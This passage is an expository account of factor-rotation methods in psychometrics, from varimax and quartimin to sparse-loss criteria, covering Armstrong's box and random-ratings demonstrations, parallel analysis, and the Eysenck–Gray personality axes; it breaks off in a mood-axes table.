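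| Test | Quartimax, factor 1 | Quartimax, factor 2 | Varimax, factor 1 | Varimax, factor 2 | Quartimin, factor 1 | Quartimin, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Number series | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.73 |

Quartimax finds a general ability and a small leaning towards words or numbers. The quartimax score is 0.967 on these axes and 0.719 on the varimax axes. The varimax score is zero on the quartimax axes, because the squared loadings within each column are equal, and 0.039 on the varimax axes. Varimax divides the general factor between two uncorrelated skills, and every test draws on both. Quartimin finds two skills and each test loads on only one of them, but the skills correlate at 0.85.

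All three tables reproduce the same correlations, and each matches a view of the mind that someone held before the formula existed. The quartimax table is close to Spearman's view, and the quartimin table resembles the Thurstones' later view, with its correlated abilities and second-order factor. The varimax table has no zeros, because the arrows for the two kinds of test are only 32 degrees apart and perpendicular axes cannot run through both. An analyst who uses varimax assumes that abilities do not correlate and that no ability enters every test equally, and the output cannot contradict either assumption because the criterion only returns tables that fit both.

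Crawford and Ferguson (1970) put quartimax and varimax on a single scale. Their criterion is

(1 − κ) × (complexity of the rows) + κ × (complexity of the columns)

The row complexity is Carroll's sum. The column complexity is the same kind of sum over pairs of different tests within each column, and it penalizes factors on which many tests load. Setting κ to 0 gives quartimax, and setting it to 1/p gives the same orthogonal axes as varimax. In the table above, the preferred axes switch from general ability to two skills when κ passes about 0.15, so varimax, which uses 0.25 for four tests, prefers the two skills. An analyst cannot choose κ from the correlations.

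### Criteria for correlated factors

Formulas for oblique axes took longer to get right. Analysts rotating by hand had simplified a related table, the reference structure, in which each column of loadings is multiplied by a scaling number. When computers did the same, the factors tended to merge, their correlations approaching one, a problem called factor collapse. As two factors become nearly identical, the loadings needed to tell the tests apart grow without limit, but the scaling offsets this growth, so the score does not penalize it.

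One way around collapse was promax, which Hendrickson and White introduced in 1964. It has two stages (Hattori, Zhang and Preacher, 2017). The program first runs varimax and raises the loadings to a power to make a target, which shrinks small loadings much more than large ones. It then finds the oblique axes whose loadings come closest to the target. With a power of four, the ratio between the loadings 0.64 and 0.35 in the table above rises from less than two to one to more than ten to one. The user chooses the power, and Browne reports that the choice noticeably affects the quality of the solution.

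Jennrich and Sampson solved this problem in 1966 by minimizing Carroll's criterion directly on the loadings. When two factors start to merge, their loadings grow and the criterion rises, so the search moves away from the merger. Their method, direct quartimin, belongs to the oblimin family of criteria that many programs offer. The whole Crawford–Ferguson family is also safe from collapse. Kaiser's original formula can still collapse, because it is equivalent to the Crawford–Ferguson version only while the axes are at right angles.

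In 1987 Yates revised Thurstone's 1935 product criterion. His version, geomin, takes the m-th root of the product of each test's squared loadings, where m is the number of factors. Later versions add a small constant, such as 0.01, to each squared loading so that the other loadings still count when one is zero. In a table with three factors, a test satisfies geomin if one of its loadings is zero, but it needs two zeros to satisfy Carroll's criterion.

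Few users weighed such differences. Weide and Beauducel searched Google Scholar in February 2019 and found about 203,000 results for varimax, 43,100 for promax, 39,500 for oblimin and 6,050 for quartimax. Browne thinks that because computers made rotation easy, analysts with little training accepted the output without question and reviewers were reluctant to accept other methods. He also reports Yates's suspicion that psychologists had come to prefer tests that measure a single factor because the available programs gave sensible results only for those. If so, the programs succeeded on published batteries partly because psychologists had chosen tests that suited the programs.

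### Browne's trials on the box data

Browne compared the criteria on an easy data set and a hard one. The easy one was a well-known set of 24 psychological tests taken by 145 people, in which about two thirds of the tests each load mainly on one factor. The criteria gave similar and sensible tables, apart from one that collapsed when he allowed oblique axes. The hard one was a version of Thurstone's box problem with 26 measurements of boxes. Three of the measurements depend on only one of length, width and height, 21 depend on two, and two depend on all three.

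He ran each criterion from 100 random starting positions and checked whether the resulting factors matched the three dimensions. Besides the criteria above, he tried infomax and minimum entropy. Infomax rewards tables in which knowing the test tells you a lot about the factor, and vice versa. Minimum entropy rewards columns with a few large loadings.

| Criterion | Axes | Different solutions found | Starts that recovered the dimensions | Did the best-scoring solution recover them? |
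|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | orthogonal | 1 | 0 | No |
| Varimax | orthogonal | 1 | 0 | No |
| Infomax | orthogonal | 3 | 15 | No |
| Geomin | orthogonal | 4 | 27 | No |
| Minimum entropy | orthogonal | 2 | 56 | No |
| Quartimin | oblique | 1 | 0 | No |
| Varimax, Crawford–Ferguson form | oblique | unclear, most runs did not settle | 6 | No |
| Infomax | oblique | 6 | 12 | No |
| Geomin | oblique | 4 | 16 | Yes |

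The criteria that psychologists used most gave the same wrong answer from every random start, because they look for a table where each measurement loads on one factor, and in the true table some measurements load on more than one. Agreement between random starts is therefore no evidence that the axes are correct. The criteria that could recover the dimensions also had other local optima, where every small rotation makes the score worse even though a better score or a better answer exists elsewhere. Only oblique geomin gave its best score to the right answer. With the others, Browne points out, nobody could have picked out the right solution without already knowing how Thurstone had made the data.

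In 1975 Cureton and Mulaik proposed weighting each test before rotation so that mixed tests would count for little. They identified likely mixed tests by the angle between each test and the first principal component, the direction through the middle of the battery. If the tests spread evenly between the axes, mixed tests lie near the middle and pure ones further out. Browne at first thought this was a remedy. With these weights every criterion recovered the box dimensions, including varimax. But he also constructed a battery on which the weights did harm. Ten of its tests each measured one of three uncorrelated factors, and two drew weakly on two factors. The first principal component ran through the largest group of pure tests, so the method treated all ten pure tests as mixed and gave them a weight of zero. Varimax then gave loadings of 0.52 on all three factors for tests whose true loadings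 were 0.90, 0 and 0. Without the weights, it had recovered the table almost exactly. The harm largely disappeared when he let the factors correlate at 0.3.

Browne's example from practice is more troubling, because nobody knows the correct loadings. In a battery of 16 ability tests taken by 763 people, two criteria, the Crawford–Ferguson form of varimax and geomin, agreed closely. A test of memory for names loaded 0.98 under varimax and 0.96 under geomin on a long-term memory factor, and almost nothing on a reasoning factor. Browne then analysed the same 16 tests together with 17 others, in a second sample where at most 294 people had taken any given group of tests. Varimax gave the memory test loadings of 0.42 on the reasoning factor and 0.24 on the memory factor, while geomin gave 0.73 and 0.07. The smaller sample and different battery may also have contributed to the difference, but Thurstone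 had hoped that loadings would survive such changes.

Browne advised trying several criteria and many starting points. For analysts who know something about the tests, Browne also recommended specifying some loadings that ought to be zero and rotating as close to that target as the data allow. A wrong guess then shows up as a large loading where the analyst expected a zero. This method restores the judgement that the formulas had removed, and it is close to what Reyburn and Taylor recommended in 1943. Browne added that the resulting table should be checked on new data, because choosing among several solutions makes it easy to pick up chance patterns.

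Simulations by Sass and Schmitt (2010) are consistent with this. Hattori and colleagues cite them as evidence that geomin recovers loadings without bias when the true loadings have simple structure. Sass and Schmitt described the choice of criterion as a trade-off: some settings of the Crawford–Ferguson constant push each test onto one factor, while others more readily leave a test with two sizeable loadings. The better setting depends on how much the tests really load on more than one factor, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

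### Why smooth criteria miss the true zeros

A few mixed tests can cause errors in rotation even when the data are perfect. Suppose the original four tests are joined by a fifth, a set of arithmetic story problems with loadings of 0.6 on verbal and 0.3 on arithmetical ability. The pairwise formula shows that raw varimax then turns the axes by 2.1 degrees. Vocabulary, whose true loadings are 0.8 and 0, gets 0.80 and −0.03. Because this calculation uses the true loadings, a larger sample would not change the result.

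This happens because squares and fourth powers are almost flat near zero, so a small rotation that changes a zero loading to 0.03 barely worsens the criterion. The same rotation improves the criterion's value for the story problems in proportion to the angle. Some small rotation therefore always improves the total, unless the effects of the mixed tests in the battery happen to cancel out.

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, show that the problem affects any smooth, symmetric criterion for many of the sparse tables (those with many zeros) that occur in practice. In a simulation with five factors, the varimax estimates for a variable with true loadings of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 were close to those values but visibly off centre. An analyst cannot correct the error by estimating it from the data, because its size depends on the unknown true loadings.

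In a sample of a thousand people, a bias of 0.03 is about as large as the chance error in a correlation, which is roughly 1/√1000. With a hundred thousand people, the chance error falls to 0.003 but the bias does not shrink, so a confidence interval around the estimate would almost certainly exclude the true value of zero. Many users never compute such intervals and interpret all loadings above 0.3. Zhang and Preacher (2015) criticize this habit because some loadings in a table are much more accurate than others. Other statisticians have proved that varimax's bias disappears as the number of variables grows, under assumptions about the true loadings.

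### Losses that count loadings

A criterion can avoid the bias if it has a sharp corner at zero, so that it penalizes even a tiny departure from zero. The simplest such criterion is the sum of the absolute loadings, which the analyst minimizes. For the five tests, this sum is 3.7 on the true axes. Rotating the axes by a small angle φ, in radians, adds a total of 2.8φ from the four loadings that should be zero and subtracts at most 0.3φ from the story problems' contribution, so the axes stay where they are. Jennrich studied criteria of this type in 2004 and 2006 and proved that the true loadings minimize them whenever each test loads on only one factor.

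Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, extended the idea to a whole family for oblique axes:

∑ᵢ ∑ₖ |λᵢₖ|^q, with q above 0 and at most 1

(They write the exponent as p, but here p already stands for the number of tests.) When q = 1, the formula is the sum of absolute loadings. As q shrinks towards zero, every nonzero loading contributes nearly 1 whatever its size, so the formula nearly counts the nonzero loadings.

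The reason for going below q = 1 is that large mixed loadings can still pull the axes away. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven variables and two uncorrelated factors:

| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

Some loadings exceed 1 because the variables do not have unit variance. Tilting factor 1 towards factor 2 by a small angle θ increases the two zeros in the second row by 1.20θ and 0.15θ, or 1.35θ in total. It also shrinks the loadings of variables 5, 6 and 7 on factor 2 by 0.25θ, 1.05θ and 0.18θ, or 1.48θ in total. The sum of absolute loadings therefore falls, so minimizing the criterion with q = 1 replaces true zeros with nonzero loadings, mainly to shrink the loading of variable 6. With q = 0.5, a tilt of 0.01 radians adds about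 0.15 to the score through the two zeros and subtracts only about 0.01 elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues find that the true table is the minimum.

The lower exponent makes the search harder because the score has many more local optima, even close to the best solution. Browne's trials showed the same pattern, in which the criteria able to find a complicated table were the ones with several local optima. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under stated conditions, the rotated loadings approach the true ones as the sample grows. In their simulations, when the true table was sparse, the method tended to be more accurate than traditional rotation. At reasonable sample sizes, it was about as accurate as regularized estimation, which fits the factor model and penalizes nonzero loadings in a single step, and it needed less computation. Rotation with this loss is the limit of regularized estimation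 as the weight of the penalty goes to zero.

Cui and colleagues call their method Folomin, for folded loss minimization. Its losses also have a corner at zero, but they can level off for larger loadings, so that small changes in a loading of 1.05 or 1.29 no longer affect the loss. Cui and colleagues prove that for many sparse tables the method recovers the true loadings exactly when there is no sampling error. With real samples, its estimates become as precise as if the analyst had observed everyone's factor scores. In the five-factor simulation, the Folomin estimates showed no bias, and their errors matched those of an "oracle" calculation that used the factor scores. The method allows correlated factors, and Cui and colleagues say that no earlier method provably recovers sparse loadings in that case. This seems too strong given the theorem of Liu and colleagues for oblique axes, although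 the two results rest on different conditions.

The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the number of factors and that every factor has more pure tests (tests that load on it alone) than there are mixed tests pointing in any one direction. Reyburn and Taylor's 1943 objection applies again here. Suppose a battery has four vocabulary tests, three addition tests and five story-problem tests that require words and numbers equally. On verbal and arithmetical axes there are 4 + 3 + 10 = 17 nonzero loadings, and the condition fails because the five story-problem tests outnumber the three addition tests. On oblique axes through the vocabulary tests and the story problems, there are only 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, and the condition holds. Minimizing the number of nonzero loadings therefore gives a verbal ability and a story-problem ability, with addition represented as story-problem ability minus verbal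 ability.

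## 1962–1969: factor analysis tried on known objects and on random numbers

### Balls and cups of coffee

In 1962 Raymond Cattell, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, followed Thurstone's boxes with two more sets of objects whose true factors he knew. He and a colleague named Dickman analysed measurements of balls. Cattell and Sullivan (1962), in *The scientific nature of factors*, did the same for cups of coffee because, they argued, a familiar object can teach people what a mathematical model means when logic alone cannot. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969), in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, list the boxes, balls and coffee as the studies in which researchers already knew the right answer, and add that each was a single demonstration.

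Cattell (1966) cited the ball study for the view that simple structure is inherent in natural data and normally leads to oblique factors. Physical influences do tend to be correlated. For example, large balls are usually heavier than small ones. Cattell allowed that two factors might be uncorrelated, but thought the chance of a correlation of exactly zero was infinitely small.

A search for near-zero loadings will find some in any table, even a meaningless one. Cattell and Gorsuch (1963), in *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, therefore compared the ball data with two artificial, nearly random correlation matrices. For each matrix they looked for the oblique axes with the highest hyperplane count, which is the number of loadings close to zero. The ball data reached a significantly higher count. Searches from different starting positions also agreed more closely on the axes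 for the ball data than for the random matrices. Two random matrices are a small sample, but the comparison gave an estimate of how much simple structure chance can produce. It could not show that the axes were correct, since varimax returned just as reliably to the wrong axes in Browne's box trials.

### Tom Swift's metal boxes

*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) considers an analyst who, unlike Cattell and his colleagues, does not know what the factors ought to be. For the earlier demonstrations, which included bottles and geometric figures, Armstrong referred readers to the bibliography in John Overall's 1964 note on the scientific status of factors. He told a story about Tom Swift, a researcher at a metals company who knows some factor analysis but has read no geometry, metallurgy or economics. The company has received 63 unfamiliar metal objects, and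 Swift has to find a short way of classifying them.

The objects are solid rectangular boxes, seven for each of nine metals from aluminium to gold. Armstrong drew their thickness and width as random whole numbers from 1 to 4 and their length from 1 to 6, and required that no box be thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long. Swift's staff measure eleven things: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Five of these (the three dimensions, density and cost per pound) determine the other six exactly.

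Swift follows a common procedure of the time. He computes the principal components and keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardized variable has a variance of 1, so the rule keeps only components that account for more variance than a single variable. Three components meet this threshold and together account for 90.7% of the variance. He rotates them while keeping them at right angles, because he believes basic factors are independent of one another, and he interprets only loadings larger than 0.70.

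Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length load on the first component, which Swift tentatively calls "compactness". Density and cost per pound load on the second, which he calls "intensity". Length, the diagonal and cross-sectional area load on the third, which he calls "shortness" because the program happened to print their loadings with minus signs. He finds three factors instead of five, and width has no factor of its own. He plans to use the three factors to predict each object's total cost, although multiplying its weight by its cost per pound would give the exact cost.

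The good fit could mislead Swift further. Surface area and volume correlate at 0.969 in these boxes, so he might conclude that they measure the same thing. But a cube with sides of 2 has a surface area of 24 and a volume of 8, while a slab 0.1 thick and about 3.4 along each side, a shape missing from Swift's sample, has the same surface area and a volume of only about 1.1.

His staff then add nine more properties, such as hardness, melting point and reflectivity. The same procedure now gives five components, which he names impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong was making fun of published work. He mentions Cattell's analysis of 72 variables for 69 national cultures, which produced twelve factors with names such as "enlightened affluence" and "bourgeois philistinism".

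### What the defenders answered

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Armstrong had shown the effects of bad methods and was wrong to blame factor analysis in general. They could not get Armstrong's data, so they used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had generated in 1970 by similar rules. Swift's method gave nearly the same three components. They then replaced the components with a proper factor model, chose the number of factors by other methods, including a comparison with random data, and rotated obliquely by direct quartimin. This gave four factors. The table compares some of their loadings with those from Swift's method with four components. It omits the fourth factor, on which density and cost per pound load in both analyses.

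| Measurement | Varimax: thickness | Varimax: width | Varimax: length | Quartimin: thickness | Quartimin: width | Quartimin: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Width | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 |
| Length | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 |
| Cross-sectional area (width × length) | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
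| Edge length (4 × the sum of all three) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Volume (the product of all three) | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Cross-sectional area does not depend on thickness, and its loading on thickness falls from 0.34 to 0.00 with oblique axes. The oblique axes do better because Armstrong's rules made the dimensions correlate, which axes at right angles cannot represent. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by those rules, thickness and width correlated at 0.60, width and length at 0.37, and thickness and length at 0.22.

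But the number of factors mattered more than the angle between them. Armstrong had printed the four-component table, with loadings of 0.96 for thickness, 0.90 for width and 0.99 for length, and he agreed that it looked very reasonable to anyone who knew the theory. He objected that Swift had no reason to prefer four components to three. Preacher and MacCallum's best answer is that comparison with random data gives four without any knowledge of boxes. They also relied on how easily they could interpret the four- and five-factor tables, which is much easier for someone who already knows the answer.

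Preacher and MacCallum also objected to Armstrong's choice of variables. No analysis separated density from cost per pound, which Armstrong counted as a failure. But a common factor must influence at least two variables, and only one of Swift's measurements depended on cost. Density influenced two measurements, density itself and weight, but they cite a recommendation of at least four per factor. Density and cost also go together among Armstrong's metals, since gold is both the densest and the most expensive. Volume and weight are products of other quantities, while the factor model assumes that measurements are weighted sums of the factors.

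This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it requires the analyst to know a lot in advance. Swift could not have known that he needed three more measurements of cost, because he did not know that cost was one of the things he was looking for. Preacher and MacCallum concede that a researcher may lack this information, but say the researcher should at least have a rough idea of what each variable represents. Armstrong similarly asked researchers to write down, before the analysis, how many factors they expected, which variables belonged to them and whether the factors should correlate.

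### When recovery works

Tucker and colleagues went beyond single demonstrations by simulating 54 correlation matrices, each for twenty variables with known factors. They thought the usual model was too simple for real data. In their simulations, each variable depended on three or seven major factors, which an experimenter would want to study, and on a unique part. Many variables also depended slightly on a large number of minor factors, which represented the small influences that no test designer can control. Tucker and colleagues varied the number of major factors, the share of the variance that came from them, and how far the minor factors made the data depart from the usual model.

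Recovery was better when there were fewer major factors, when those factors accounted for more of the variance, and when the data were closer to the model. When the data were far from the model, the choice among three methods of extracting factors made little difference. The batteries also covered the factors unevenly, which strongly affected the results. In one battery with seven factors, the sum of squared intended loadings was 7.52 for the best-covered factor and 1.16 for the worst.

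So factor analysis can recover true factors when the variables cover them well and a roughly additive model holds. But Tucker and colleagues simulated whole populations, which left out the errors that come from testing a limited number of people. They also gave the intended loadings a fairly strong simple structure, so the simulations could not show whether real abilities have simple structure.

### Nine factors in random numbers

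Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, presented what looked like an ordinary study in which 50 employees had rated their supervisors on 20 traits. They kept the components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotated them. This gave nine factors, which accounted for 71% of the variance. Armstrong and Soelberg easily named each factor and recalled earlier studies that supported it. "Docility", for example, had loadings of 0.69 for patient, 0.59 for shallow and −0.53 for aggressive. "Social leadership" had loadings between 0.55 and 0.72 for warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious.

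They then revealed that the ratings were random numbers from a published table. They had attached the trait names before the analysis and had run it only once.

Chance correlations explain this result. Twenty traits form 190 pairs, and with 50 people about one pair in twenty will correlate above 0.28 or below −0.28 even if all the traits are unrelated. In an infinite sample of unrelated traits, every eigenvalue would be 1, and nine of the twenty components would account for 45% of the variance. With 50 people, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about 0.1 and 2.7. The rule of keeping those above 1 therefore retains nearly half of them, the ones that chance has made large.

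Rotation then makes chance variance look like a pattern. If nine components account for 71% of a trait's variance and share it equally, each loading is only about 0.28. Rotation looks for axes that collect this variance in one column, which would give a single loading of about 0.84. The largest loading in Armstrong and Soelberg's table is 0.88. Psychologists call this effect capitalizing on chance, and Lloyd Humphreys and his colleagues at Illinois were studying it in rotation at about the same time. Three of the nine factors in the table had only one loading above 0.5, which was a warning sign because a factor that influences only one variable is not a common factor.

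Factors are easy to name because trait words overlap in meaning and a loading may have either sign. For example, a factor combining "insensitive", "undemocratic" and "responsible" was named "fascism". Being able to name a factor is therefore weak evidence that it exists. Difficulty naming one is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist, since Swift struggled to name compactness although the correlations behind it were real. None of this is evidence that factor analysis can't recover true factors under the right conditions, because the random ratings had no factors to recover.

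Armstrong and Soelberg also surveyed 46 applied studies from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, meaning whether the factors would appear again, and 21 reported neither reliability nor validity. They left out papers that replicated known factors, so these figures mainly describe studies looking for new ones. They suggested that researchers state the expected factors in advance, compare their results with random data, or split the sample.

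### Parallel analysis

John Horn had already proposed a form of the second remedy in 1965. His method, parallel analysis, replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with the eigenvalues that chance would produce:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and list them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate random, unrelated data with the same number of people and variables, and compute their eigenvalues in the same way. Repeat this many times and average the results.
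3. Compare the two lists position by position, and keep factors until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the random one.

Armstrong and Soelberg's ratings were random, so the two lists would be about the same, and the analyst would have little reason to keep any factor. Neural network researchers later used a similar control, training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights.

Horn corrected the eigenvalues of ordinary components. Linn put the random variables into the same analysis as the real ones. In *Note on a Criterion for the Number of Common Factors*, Humphreys and Ilgen (1969) observed that Linn's ratios of real to random variance fluctuated widely, and they proposed a variation on these procedures. The version that Preacher and MacCallum credit to Horn and to Humphreys and Ilgen starts by replacing each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the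 test's communality, usually the share of its variance that can be predicted from the other tests.

The change affects how many factors Swift's boxes yield. With communalities on the diagonal, the eigenvalues are 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52 and 0.09, and Preacher and MacCallum found that the first four exceed those of random data. With ones on the diagonal, the third eigenvalue is 1.10. Random data for 63 objects and 11 variables would give a third eigenvalue of about 1.3, so only two components would pass Horn's comparison, fewer than Swift kept. Thickness, width and length overlap so much that the first component accounts for most of their variance, and what remains of each looks no bigger than noise.

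Preacher and MacCallum also tried the method on real scores from the 24 psychological tests that were Browne's easy case. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.014, so the old rule kept five components. Parallel analysis kept four factors, which after oblique rotation corresponded to verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability and memory. But parallel analysis determines only how many factors to keep, not which axes to choose.

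### Split samples and the congruence coefficient

To split a sample, the analyst divides the people at random into two groups, factors each group separately and compares the loadings. Armstrong and Soelberg wanted researchers to publish both tables so that readers could compare them by eye. A common numerical comparison is the congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt introduced in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker popularized. If a factor has loadings xᵢ in one group and yᵢ in the other, the coefficient is

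c = ∑ᵢ xᵢyᵢ / √(∑ᵢ xᵢ² × ∑ᵢ yᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient is 1 if the two columns of loadings are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it measures each loading from zero rather than from the column's average, so a general factor with nearly equal loadings on every test can match itself in a second sample. By custom, analysts call values from 0.85 to 0.94 fair similarity and treat factors with a value of 0.95 or more as the same.

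These thresholds can be too generous. In the previous section's example of correlated abilities, the general factor from quartimax and the verbal factor from varimax have a congruence of 0.96, so an analyst would customarily treat them as the same factor. When all the loadings are positive, the congruence coefficient is high almost regardless of their pattern.

Chance can also raise the congruence between two groups' factors. Analysts often rotate one group's factors to match the other's before comparing them, and with many factors a good match is easy to find. For example, two unrelated nine-factor spaces for twenty variables will nearly always contain a pair of directions, one in each space, with a congruence above 0.9. A fair comparison therefore requires repeating the calculation on random data.

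Even with a proper baseline, splitting a sample only guards against sampling error. Preacher and MacCallum repeated Swift's procedure on a separately generated table of correlations. Thickness loaded 0.95 and volume 0.88 on compactness, compared with Swift's 0.94 and 0.93, and length loaded 0.95 on shortness both times. Swift could have split his shipment in two and found compactness and shortness in each half, because the same procedure leads to the same mistake when the boxes are made by the same rules.

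## 1955–2015: are rotated factors real? Intelligence, personality and mood

Splitting a sample guards against chance results, but it can't show which axes are right. Two psychologists can find the same factor space in both halves of the same sample and still choose different axes for it. This happened with personality, mood and, in part, intelligence. The two sides largely agreed on the factor space, so they could not settle the dispute from the correlations and had to look for other evidence.

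### Eysenck's axes and Gray's

In the 1940s the London psychologist Hans Eysenck factor-analysed the symptoms of wartime "neurotics". He came to describe people by two uncorrelated dimensions, extraversion and neuroticism (emotional instability). He then looked for a cause of each in the brain. In his 1967 theory, a system in the brainstem keeps the cortex of introverts more aroused than that of extraverts. Introverts therefore form conditioned responses, including fears, more easily, and an introvert who is also emotionally unstable is at risk of an anxiety disorder.

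Eysenck's student Jeffrey Gray accepted the plane but thought that the causes lay along other axes. He called them anxiety, meaning sensitivity to punishment, and impulsivity, meaning sensitivity to reward. Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, put the rotation at about 30 degrees. With E for extraversion and N for neuroticism, that gives

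anxiety = 0.87 N − 0.50 E

impulsivity = 0.50 N + 0.87 E

Solving for E gives 0.87 × impulsivity − 0.50 × anxiety, so an extravert is more sensitive to reward than to punishment. N is 0.50 × impulsivity + 0.87 × anxiety, the combined strength of both sensitivities. Extraversion and neuroticism are mixtures of Gray's factors, just as anxiety and impulsivity are mixtures of Eysenck's.

Accounts of Gray's theory differ on the angle between his anxiety axis and neuroticism. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes his anxiety as roughly two parts neuroticism to one part introversion, which puts the angle at about 27 degrees. Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, give 45 degrees, or equal parts of each. If one set of axes follows real causes, the angle is a fact about the brain, and this much disagreement suggests that the evidence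 did not determine it precisely.

Gray's case against Eysenck started from conditioning. In highly arousing eye-blink conditioning experiments, introverts learned less well than extraverts. Eysenck could explain this by arguing that too much arousal shuts learning down, but the frightening events supposed to start a neurosis are highly arousing too. In other studies, conditioning correlated with impulsivity, not sociability. Pickering and Corr point out that impulsivity lies at right angles to the axis that runs toward neurotic introverts, where the anxiety disorders are found. Gray also doubted that conditioning could produce the anxious state at all. Pain makes an animal cry out and jump about, but a signal that pain is coming makes it quiet and still, so the animal is not transferring its reaction from the pain to the signal.

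Gray's positive evidence came from drugs and brain lesions. According to *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models*, more than fifty years ago he compared the behavioural effects of a barbiturate that relieves anxiety with those of damage to two connected brain regions, the septum and the hippocampus. The effects were similar across a few experiments, and he proposed that the drug works through those regions. He then defined anxiety by the behaviours that anti-anxiety drugs change. The drugs mainly changed how animals responded to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, and hardly changed responses to reward itself. The definition would be circular if the drugs had changed a random collection of behaviours. Later drugs with different chemistry had the same behavioural effects and acted on the same brain systems.

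The drugs altered one kind of sensitivity and barely changed the other, which is evidence about the axes that correlations cannot provide. The argument is weakest at the step from animals to questionnaires. Gray had to assume that the system he found in the laboratory makes people differ along a particular diagonal of Eysenck's plane. Pickering and Corr call this step the major challenge for researchers who work on the theory.

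Zinbarg and Revelle tried to decide between Eysenck's and Gray's theories by testing people, because they thought it "impossible to discriminate between these two theories on psychometric grounds". Eysenck's theory predicts that introverts learn better than extraverts from cues for both punishment and reward, while Gray's predicts that introverts learn better from cues for punishment and extraverts from cues for reward. In four experiments, people learned when to respond to a cue and when to hold back. Depending on the cue, a response could earn a reward, avoid a punishment, bring a punishment or forfeit a reward. Scores for anxiety and impulsivity predicted performance more strongly and consistently than scores for extraversion and neuroticism, which favours Gray's axes. But the results contradicted both men's predictions about extraversion, as well as Gray's assumption that sensitivity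 to punishment and sensitivity to reward work separately. In all four experiments, high anxiety hindered learning more in impulsive people than in others, and in two of them it helped the less impulsive.

A result like this is hard to interpret because, if all four scales lay exactly in one plane, each pair could be computed from the other. The best weighted sum of anxiety and impulsivity would then predict performance exactly as well as the best weighted sum of extraversion and neuroticism. If Gray's axes are rotated 45 degrees from Eysenck's, anxiety times impulsivity equals (N² − E²)/2, so an interaction on Gray's axes is a difference of squares on Eysenck's. An experiment can show that performance has a simpler description on one set of axes, for example that learning from reward depends on impulsivity alone. This applies Thurstone's search for zeros to the effects of the factors instead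 of their loadings. Real questionnaires never lie exactly in one plane, so some of the advantage of the anxiety and impulsivity scales may also come from their being better scales.

Later work on the theory went beyond two dimensions. In 2000 Gray and Neil McNaughton divided sensitivity to punishment into fear, which makes an animal escape from danger, and anxiety, which arises from a conflict of goals, as when a hungry animal must approach a place where a predator may be. Their evidence again included drug studies. Robert and Caroline Blanchard found that rats behaved one way when a cat was present and another way, which included cautious investigation, when a cat might be near. Drugs that reduce panic changed the first set of behaviours, and drugs that reduce anxiety changed the second. Pickering and Corr still place both systems on one punishment axis, as a working hypothesis. However,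 when Corr and Cooper (2016) built a questionnaire for the revised theory, they found six factors: fear, anxiety and four kinds of approach to reward.

The drug evidence first supported Gray's rotation but then split one of his axes in two, so it confirmed neither pair of axes. *The Conceptual Nervous System and Personality* reports that the links between people's trait scores and their responses to reward and punishment varied widely. Evidence from brain imaging is sparse. *Local Synchronization of Resting-State Dynamics Encodes Gray's Trait Anxiety* counts only a few studies, one of which linked Gray's trait anxiety to more grey matter in the amygdala and hippocampus. A 2026 review, *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease*, calls Gray's framework "influential, though partly hypothetical" and uses the Big Five traits to describe personality instead.

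### Two ways to describe a mood

In 1980 James Russell proposed that feelings lie on a circle around two axes, one running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. He had people sort 28 words for feelings into categories and judge how similar the words were. He also had 343 people rate how well the words described their current mood. The results all roughly fit the circle.

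Five years later David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed several studies in which people had rated their moods. After varimax rotation, the same two factors consistently came first. Watson and Tellegen called them positive affect, which runs from sluggish to enthusiastic, and negative affect, which runs from calm to distressed. The two pairs of axes are about 45 degrees apart. The table shows an idealized version with eight words spaced evenly around the circle and no unique variance.

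| Word | Pleasure | Arousal | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Excited | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Astonished | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
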